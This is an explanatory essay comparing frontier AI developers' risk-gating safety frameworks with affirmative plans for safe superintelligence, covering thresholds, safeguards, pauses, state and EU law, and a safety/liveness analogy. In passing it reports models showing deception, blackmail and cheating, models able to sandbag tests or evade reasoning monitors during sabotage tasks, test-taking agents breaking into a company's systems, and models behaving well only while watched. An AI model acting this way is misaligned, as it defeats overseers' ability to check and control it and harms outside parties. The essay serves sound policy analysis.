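# Risk-gating policies and affirmative plans for making superintelligence safe

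## The difference between a risk gate and a plan

In a risk-gating policy, an AI developer states in advance what evidence of danger will make it delay, restrict or stop work on a model. An affirmative plan describes how to get from the present to a lasting situation in which very capable AI is safe, or in which nobody has built it, and gives reasons to expect this to work. Both address the prospect of superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The companies that train the most capable models are known as frontier developers and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from people who run these companies.

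In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes about "powerful AI", a near-equivalent of superintelligence that he describes as a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks what would worry a national security adviser about a country of 50 million such geniuses. The first worry would be losing control of them. Training a model is closer to growing something than to building it, and models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating, so the geniuses might pursue ends that nobody chose and would have a fair chance of prevailing. Obedient geniuses would also be dangerous, because terrorists could use them for mass destruction, and a dictator or rogue company that controlled all of them could seize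 power over everyone else. Amodei thinks loss of control is likely enough to need serious work, though he doesn't think it is inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and holds that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September 2026 that the risks were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready (Fortune, 2026). The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on what the builders and the societies around them choose to do, and rejected the picture of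 AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds. Gates and plans are both attempts to make some of those choices in advance.

### Gates, plans and end states

A risk gate is a rule that makes the next step of development or release depend on evidence about danger or safety. It can take two forms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens while the evidence is missing.

A tripwire lets work continue unless evidence of danger appears, just as a bank card works until the account reaches its overdraft limit. A stage gate blocks the next stage of work until the required evidence has been provided, just as a learner can't drive alone until they pass a driving test. If nobody checks the evidence, work continues under a tripwire, but the next stage can't begin under a stage gate.

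One rule can start as a tripwire and turn into a stage gate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such rules for AI in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He calls the rules if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development for as long as it takes to get them there. His X is the ability to coach a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Until a model comes near that point, the developer works as before. After it, two conditions apply:

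- The developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such coaching out of it.
- The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

A developer that can't meet the conditions is not allowed to deploy the model or even keep it. Developers must now have working safeguards before they release a model, whereas previously they had no conditions to meet.

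An affirmative plan, unlike a risk gate, describes a route from the present to an acceptable end state, with reasons to expect it to work. The end state is a lasting situation in which the danger no longer needs emergency management. For example, a household that owes money on four credit cards might write down what it earns, what it will stop buying, which debt it will clear first and the month in which it will make the last payment. Its end state is to have no debts and an income larger than its bills. A month in which the household buys nothing doesn't count, because it can't keep that up.

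The end state for superintelligence might be a world where such systems exist and reliably cause no catastrophe, or one where stable arrangements keep anyone from building them. A halt in training that holds only while everyone stays on alert would be an intermediate step toward one of these end states.

### Two questions for any document

A risk gate and a plan differ in what they require people to do when danger appears, and in where we would be if people followed every instruction.

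A household with an overdraft limit knows to stop spending when it reaches the limit, but it can stay just inside that limit for twenty years and still be overdrawn. A repayment plan includes the month when the balance should reach zero, but many households with one haven't written down what to do if the car breaks down or a job ends.

Karnofsky's commitment answers the first question precisely: the developer must restrict the model and secure the weights, and if neither is possible, do without the model. If a developer follows the commitment to the letter, terrorists will be very unlikely to get weapons coaching from its models. We can't conclude anything about other dangers, or about other developers unless they make the same commitment or a regulator imposes it on them.

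A harder case is AI that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and so quickly reach that point. METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considers this case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the essay that gave this type of policy its name. Adequate protection against such a system might need major advances in basic science, which could take a long and unpredictable time, and METR suggests that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until they arrive. A developer that fully complied with this commitment would stop and wait for discoveries that the policy itself can't supply.

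A plan also has to account for other developers, whereas a company's policy binds only that company. METR recognized that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so its essay allows an exception. If a developer finds its rivals' work unacceptably dangerous and has exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, it may in some scenarios keep scaling up its own models, provided it admits to its staff, its board and the authorities that doing so is no longer safe. A developer could therefore follow its policy in full and still be scaling up models after declaring it unsafe to do so.

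Some public statements are neither risk gates nor plans. By July 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, these proposals leave open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would decide. They therefore provide no instruction for when danger appears and no goal to work toward, though endorsing them may still matter a great deal politically.

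### A plan is not a safety case

Developers also write safety cases, which are easy to confuse with plans because both are arguments for optimism. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. A plan, by contrast, is an argument that a sequence of steps ends well.

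A safety case is like a mechanic's certificate that a car is roadworthy, and a plan is like a route to the coast. The certificate doesn't help the driver find the coast, and the route can be good even if the car fails its inspection and has to be repaired first. Similarly, a plan for superintelligence could be sound even when nobody can make a safety case for the newest model, because the plan's first step might be to leave that model switched off.

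The two also fail for different reasons. A safety case depends on the setting in which a model is used. If it assumes that the model answers questions behind a filter, it lapses when the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then run the model without the filter. A plan can fail even if every safety case along the way was correct. A rival may skip a step, a government may refuse its part, or nobody may know how to write the safety case for the next model. Anthropic acknowledged something like the last possibility when it announced its first policy in 2023. It had not yet written the safeguards for its higher danger levels, and it warned that they might depend on assurance methods that were still "unsolved research problems".

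In practice, safety cases are part of risk gates. Developers' frameworks commonly call for a test of a model's abilities before the developer adds safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and then for either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. The developer uses the safety case to show that the model should pass the gate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic promised in an earlier version of its policy to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This was a safety case, although the name suggests a plan, because Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks from such a model to an acceptable level.

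### Where developers' safety frameworks came from

The published frameworks go back to September 2023. In an essay that month, METR defined a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. The two camps didn't have to agree about when AI would become dangerous, because if the tests were accurate, work would stop where dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue. METR presented these policies as a first step and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough without regulation.

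Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A program that only plays chess sits at the lowest level, and each higher level requires stricter safeguards. The policy implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to comply. Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale, but the comparison fits only part of it. Pre-market testing is a stage gate, whereas the 2023 policy also worked as a tripwire, because a developer could keep training until a model showed signs of the next level. A month later, Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, gave the general idea a more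 exact name, "evaluation-gated scaling".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks by the time of Karnofsky's primer. The larger push came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one; four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The titles vary (OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", Magic an "AGI Readiness Policy"), and not every framework includes a promise to stop. Nine of the twelve companies state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

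Lawmakers then built on the companies' frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and Williams and Freund count New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the other laws that build on these frameworks. Adoption is still uneven, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral.

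### Mixed documents

Few of these documents are purely a gate or purely a plan. METR's 2023 essay, the founding text for gates, contains a short plan. In it, several developers adopt policies within months, outsiders compare and criticise them, and the developers learn from using them. The tested practices and the people who ran them then contribute to audits, national regulation and international enforcement. Each step has a reason, but the goal is a system of rules for AI, which is more modest than a world with safe superintelligence. Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 combines gates with recommendations to the whole industry and a roadmap of non-binding goals. A plan can also contain a gate, for example by letting companies train larger models only once outside inspectors can verify their safeguards. The two questions therefore work best when applied to one part of a document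 at a time.

The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction when it grades companies. It gives one grade for safety frameworks and another for "existential safety", which partly depends on whether a company has published a credible and detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe.

| Company | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
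| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | C- | F |

The right-hand column is only a rough measure of planning. It also covers how a company monitors its own use of its models, what safety research it publishes and how much it supports outside researchers, and the graders decided for themselves how to weigh those things.

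## The parts of a risk-gating policy, from threshold to restart

A complete risk gate has eight parts, which a town's swimming beach can illustrate. The threat is that sewage makes swimmers ill. The threshold is the bacteria count above which the council lets nobody swim, and the test is a weekly water sample. Because a sample can miss the worst patch, the council leaves a safety margin by acting on counts a little below the threshold. Somebody has the authority to close the beach. The safeguard is a treatment works upstream that should keep the count down. If it breaks, the response is for lifeguards to raise a red flag. The restart condition is two clean samples in a row, after which they lower the flag. Without a restart condition, the beach either stays shut for good or reopens under pressure from local businesses.

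AI developers' policies have the same parts, though the companies wrote some parts much more carefully than others. Anthropic had to use most of them in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never applied to a model before. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force at the time, and Anthropic replaced it in February 2026.

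### The threat and the threshold

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. They use it to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks in its December 2025 survey. Three threats recur across the frameworks, namely help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's adds large-scale manipulation and models that act against their developers' intentions to the three recurring threats, while Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

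The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The word "significantly" is a problem because a search engine already helps such people a little, and a good textbook helps them more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has a similar threshold for biological and chemical weapons but sets a baseline. To meet it, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI also defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

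No company clearly states how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what that level is or when it rises.

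Even a precise threshold can give warning too late. In OpenAI's framework, one sign that a model has reached the top level for AI self-improvement is that it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, AI research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months. OpenAI therefore pairs it with an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to measure.

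Some dangers never get a threshold. OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the ability can be measured. A model's ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests, or to sabotage the safeguards around it, therefore falls into a separate group that OpenAI studies and handles with more general responses. This is a reasonable way to run a testing programme, but it leaves some of the most worrying abilities with the least definite rules. Stelling and colleagues also scored most companies near zero on any commitment to look for risks that nobody has yet identified.

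### The test and its safety margin

A developer tests a model to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. The worry is what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so the tests should not let refusals hide its abilities. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic tested models without the safety training that would make them refuse, and allowed for the tools and extra training that a realistic attacker could add. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse and treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It starts with automated tests that have pass marks set in advance, and follows up where necessary with "deep dives" such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts. The final determination rests on "holistic judgment" as well as the pass marks.

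For Opus 4, the most telling evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The margins of error were wide, and a written plan falls far short of an actual weapon, but Anthropic considered the result too close to its level of concern to clear the model.

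*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that Opus 4 was over it. Under version 2.2, this doubt was enough to trigger the stronger protections. According to METR, which quotes the rule, Anthropic could keep its ordinary protections, called ASL-2, only while it was confident that a model fell "sufficiently far below" the thresholds. A firm answer would have needed more study, whereas the stronger protections were ready. Anthropic also wanted to practice using them, so that it could find faults and reduce the nuisance to ordinary users before a model definitely needed ASL-3. It called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove the protections if later work showed that the model did not need them.

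This kind of safety margin shifts the burden of proof. The stronger protections took effect because nobody could demonstrate safety, which makes the rule more like a stage gate than a tripwire.

OpenAI acted on the same principle fifteen months later. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical, its highest level of cyber ability, in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI began tightening security at once. It confirmed the capability only on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a working attack that ran commands on the underlying computer.

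Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a more formal margin. The company sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level, with enough lead time to last until the next full assessment. An alert leads to a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. But if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

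None of the three companies gives a number for how much doubt is too much. In the two real cases, the developers were unsure and chose caution, which deserves some credit, but another management team could read the same wording and wait. A margin also helps only if the tests detect some sign of the danger.

### Who decides

At each of these companies, test results go to someone inside the company who can act on them. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee provides oversight. The chief executive can also accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it.

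Stelling and colleagues found this part weak across the industry. The median company scored zero for having an executive whose job is risk, and Anthropic was the only one to describe such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In the Opus 4 case, Anthropic wrote the threshold, judged the tests, approved the safeguards and stood to profit from selling the model. This doesn't make its decision in May 2025 wrong, and that decision was cautious, but outsiders who want to know whether the next one is sound have to rely mostly on what the company chooses to publish.

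### The safeguard

Once a model crosses a threshold, or may have crossed it, the policy calls for two kinds of safeguards. Security measures keep attackers from stealing the weights, and deployment measures keep users from extracting dangerous help. Deployment measures depend on security, because a thief who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

METR reproduces the requirements Anthropic set itself for counting a model as protected at ASL-3. The company had to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and have testers with realistic resources try to break through. It also had to show that it could repair breaches quickly, and specify in advance what evidence would indicate that the system was working. Other requirements covered trusted customers who get a less restricted version, and copies of the model running on other companies' systems.

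Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 that most customers would not have noticed. It used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of material about weapons, and it offered rewards to people who found ways round them. It also reported more than a hundred security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. It limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, this limit gives defenders time to notice a theft.

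Anthropic had just narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders under that standard. There may have been good reasons for this, since stopping a determined employee with broad access is extremely hard. But if a developer can change a requirement shortly before it falls due, the policy constrains the developer less than the text suggests.

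Risk-gating policies are often vaguest about how well a safeguard must work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, welcomes its clearer structure but objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". xAI, by contrast, published numerical limits, which METR quotes. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Anyone can check limits like these, but a clear limit can still be weak, since a model that lied in two cases out of five would pass.

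Developers have left the safeguards for future models largely unwritten. Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate beyond the current frontier, so it may not choose specific measures until a model reaches the relevant level. This is honest, and probably unavoidable for some dangers, but it means nobody can assess the safeguards before they are urgently needed.

A rival's release can also lower the standard a developer has to meet. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change and that it stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind takes other companies' public models into account when it estimates how much risk its own release would add, so a competitor's careless release lowers that estimate.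 Each decision makes sense on its own, because withholding a dangerous capability that is already widely available achieves little. But Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies reason this way, all their standards may fall together.

### When the safeguard is missing

Version 2.2 included fallbacks in case a model needed ASL-3 protection before Anthropic could provide it. The company would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, and if the failure was in security, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model of similar or greater ability until the security standard was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient. Anthropic never had to apply these rules to Opus 4, because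 the model's safeguards were ready on the day of release.

Other companies make weaker or less exact commitments. The table below shows which frameworks contain conditions for halting development and which contain conditions for halting release, based on METR's count. The last column draws on clauses METR quotes.

| Company | Halts development | Withholds release | Condition for resuming or releasing |
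|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Required standard in place and sufficient |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Company has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Company has identified adequate mitigations |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Only implied: the required level of protection |
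| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Yes, by implication | Yes | No explicit restart rule |
| Magic | Yes | No | Tests are ready, or the danger is under control |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | None |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Further safeguards in place |
| Naver | No | Yes | Safeguards have proved effective |
| xAI | No | Yes | Test scores within set limits |
| Cohere | No | No | None |

The "yes" for Google DeepMind needs a qualification, because its framework is in effect a promise to withhold release, with only a loose condition on development. METR counted it as a "yes" because the framework lists what makes a model acceptable for "further development or deployment", which suggests that an unacceptable model would have to wait. However, version 3.1 requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. For models that speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk use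 inside the company. Neither rule restricts further training. Security for the weights does bear on training, but the company can accept a lower level than it recommends if, for instance, that level matches what others provide for similar models.

Even the explicit restart conditions are weak. Most require only that the company has found safeguards it considers adequate. Read literally, OpenAI's framework ends the halt once the company has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, even if it has not yet put them in place. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires such safeguards to reduce the risk during development too.

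### A halt and a restart

In summer 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. When it announced its suspicions about Astra on 7 August, it also paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires.

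Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's largest planned training run as still on hold, along with a significant number of other workloads. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

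This is evidence that a gate can make a company accept a substantial burden. OpenAI held back its largest run and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. But the framework's rule was not the only cause. The two-week pause followed a break-in and would presumably have happened without any threshold. OpenAI also applied "halt further development" selectively, continuing smaller training runs and tests under tighter controls. It could fairly answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, so the full halt did not apply.

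The restart is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. In mid-August 2026 it was still promising to do so, so it worked out the conditions for resuming while the work was on hold, then judged for itself that it had met them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists many improvements over the previous model, including better resistance to misuse and better compliance with security restrictions. It also reports a weakness in one safeguard, which is to read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, having concluded two days earlier that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize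 the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for release.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

| Part | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
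| Thresholds | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Test | Automated tests, with deep dives where necessary | "Early warning" tests before a new frontier model's first external release |
| Safety margin | Work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
| Decision maker | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from an internal group | "Appropriate governance function" |
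| Safeguard | High: before release. Critical: during development too | Before external release and some internal uses; weight security throughout |
| If it is missing | High: no release. Critical: halt development | No external release; no explicit halt |
| Restart condition | Safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | None |

OpenAI has the stricter rule at the top of its scale, but Google DeepMind considers a wider range of risks. Google DeepMind's lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, includes a level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their surroundings that the company can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Models at that level get periodic checks, which also cover how the company uses them internally.

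Google DeepMind is also unusually frank about the limits of acting alone. It recommends very strong security for an AI that could replace any of Google's own teams working on AI capabilities, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. It also says that certain other safeguards, which it doesn't list, would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. A risk-gating policy has no part that would get other organisations to do this.

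None of the frameworks does well against the criteria of Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, and they scored whether a commitment appears in a document, which can differ from what a company does. Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Companies attach phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to steps as serious as pausing development, so it is hard to predict what they will do or to show afterwards that they broke a promise. Some had also weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

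The same paper reports that a company could score 54%, three times the median, just by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median company scored 20%. Appointing a risk officer and an auditor requires no new science. For analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices added up to only 39%, and the missing methods may not exist yet.

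### What the law asks for

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and lists the subjects it must cover. The subjects METR quotes include the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The developer must also review its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. But the developer decides what the framework says on each subject, and a vague framework gives it less to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

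New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the news site The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits partly address the problem of companies assessing their own work.

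The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a full gate. Signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first take measures to make the risks acceptable. This rule covers development as well as release, which is more than several of the companies promise in their own policies, although each signatory still defines what is acceptable. Some developers now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for it.

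None of the four requires a developer to describe an end state. California's list of subjects also covers incident response, internal governance and the risks of a company's own use of its models, but not where the development of ever more capable models is supposed to lead. The EU Code's one forward-looking rule is that when signatories divide a risk into tiers, at least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. They don't have to plan any further ahead than that.

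## What a gate can guarantee and what it cannot

Suppose a developer has every part of a gate in place and follows every rule. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out a distinction for proving programs correct that helps explain what this would achieve.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) looked for a way to prove that programs with several processes running at the same time are correct, because the processes can interleave in too many orders to test. A full proof has to cover both safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his main example, one process puts messages into a buffer with limited room and another takes them out. A safety property of this program is that no process ever adds a message to a full buffer or takes one from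 an empty buffer. A liveness property would be that every message eventually gets through.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized these ideas. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs.

- P is a safety property if every violation happens at an identifiable point and is beyond repair. For each run σ outside P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ gives a run in P.
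- P is a liveness property if it is never too late to satisfy it. For every finite opening α, there is a continuation β such that the whole run αβ is in P.

They also proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof takes the smallest safety property that contains P, then adds a liveness property that excludes exactly the runs that the safety property allows but P does not. A complete description of what we want from a system can therefore be split into things that must never happen and things that must eventually happen.

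A system can easily satisfy the first half by doing nothing. In *Liveness*, a lesson from an online course, Lamport considers the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections (editing the same file, for instance) at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any process in satisfies this rule. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the newsletter Computer Things, states more generally that a system that "just sits there and does nothing" satisfies all safety properties. This is true of every ban on doing something, but not of deadlines. An idle program would violate "the program finishes within a billion years", which Lamport points out is also a safety property, since anyone who waits a billion years can see that it has failed.

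These terms were made for programs, so applying them to AI policy is an analogy. A risk gate is a ban on taking the next step while the evidence is bad or, under a stage gate, missing. A developer that trains nothing obeys it. "We reach a lasting situation in which superintelligence is safe" is a liveness property, and no list of bans on risky steps implies it. Even an end state without superintelligence requires somebody to set up arrangements that keep anyone from building it. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to make superintelligence safe unless the promise has a deadline.

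The analogy has limits. A programmer can sometimes prove that a program never reaches a bad state, but AI developers mostly rely on tests, which cover a small sample of what a model might do. The ban also applies to unapproved steps rather than to catastrophes, so a developer can keep its promise to release no model that fails its tests and still release a dangerous model that passed them. How often this happens depends on the tests and on how the developer handles unclear results.

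### What the default changes

An invented example shows how much the default matters. A developer tests 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. Each test shows signs of danger, shows that the model is safe, or is inconclusive.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Tripwire | Stage gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of danger | 80 | 90 | Stops | Stops |
| Unclear | 15 | 270 | Proceeds | Stops |
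| Shown to be safe | 5 | 540 | Proceeds | Proceeds |

Under a tripwire, 20 dangerous and 810 safe models proceed, so 2.4% of the models that proceed are dangerous. Under a stage gate, 5 dangerous and 540 safe models proceed, and the share falls to 0.9%. The test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the 285 models with unclear results, which only the tripwire lets through.

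The stricter default holds back 40% of the safe models, compared with 10% under the tripwire, which means 18 more safe models are held back for each additional dangerous one it stops. This is worthwhile if letting a dangerous model through is more than 18 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That probably isn't true of a model that might occasionally insult a customer, but it clearly is true of one that might help somebody kill thousands of people.

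Small error rates also add up over many models. If ten models proceed under the tripwire, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰, or about 22%. Under the stage gate it is about 9%, which is still far too high if "dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe.

This arithmetic assumes that every model is either safe or dangerous, that the share of dangerous models and the error rates stay the same, and that a model the developer stops stays stopped. It also assumes that errors are independent from one model to the next and that no other developer matters. Several of these assumptions are unrealistic:

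- A company's models resemble one another and take similar tests, so one blind spot can let several dangerous models through. With the same average error rate, the chance of at least one failure in ten would then be lower than 22%, but the failures would come in clusters.
- Developers rework a model that fails and test it again. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing a stage gate each time, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.
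- A capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If dangerous models passed the stage gate as often as safe ones, 10% of the models that proceeded would be dangerous, the same share as with no test at all.
- While one developer holds a model back, a rival may release something worse.

The share of dangerous models is also likely to rise as models become more capable, and no developer knows what that share is. So the example can't be used to estimate the risk of any real policy, but it does show that a developer can cut the risk a good deal without improving its tests, by changing what it does when it doesn't know whether a model is dangerous.

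### Who has to prove what

A stage gate puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the law does on drug makers. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that developers should have to show their work stays below those limits. "A mere absence of clear evidence of danger" would not be enough. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It doesn't specify a period, and a real rule would need one, since 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 per century.

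Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. In one of their proposed tests, the developer has to tell apart two models that give identical answers by examining their internals. One model follows instructions because its developer trained it to, and the other does so only while it believes someone is watching. This is a much harder test than asking a model dangerous questions and checking whether it answers.

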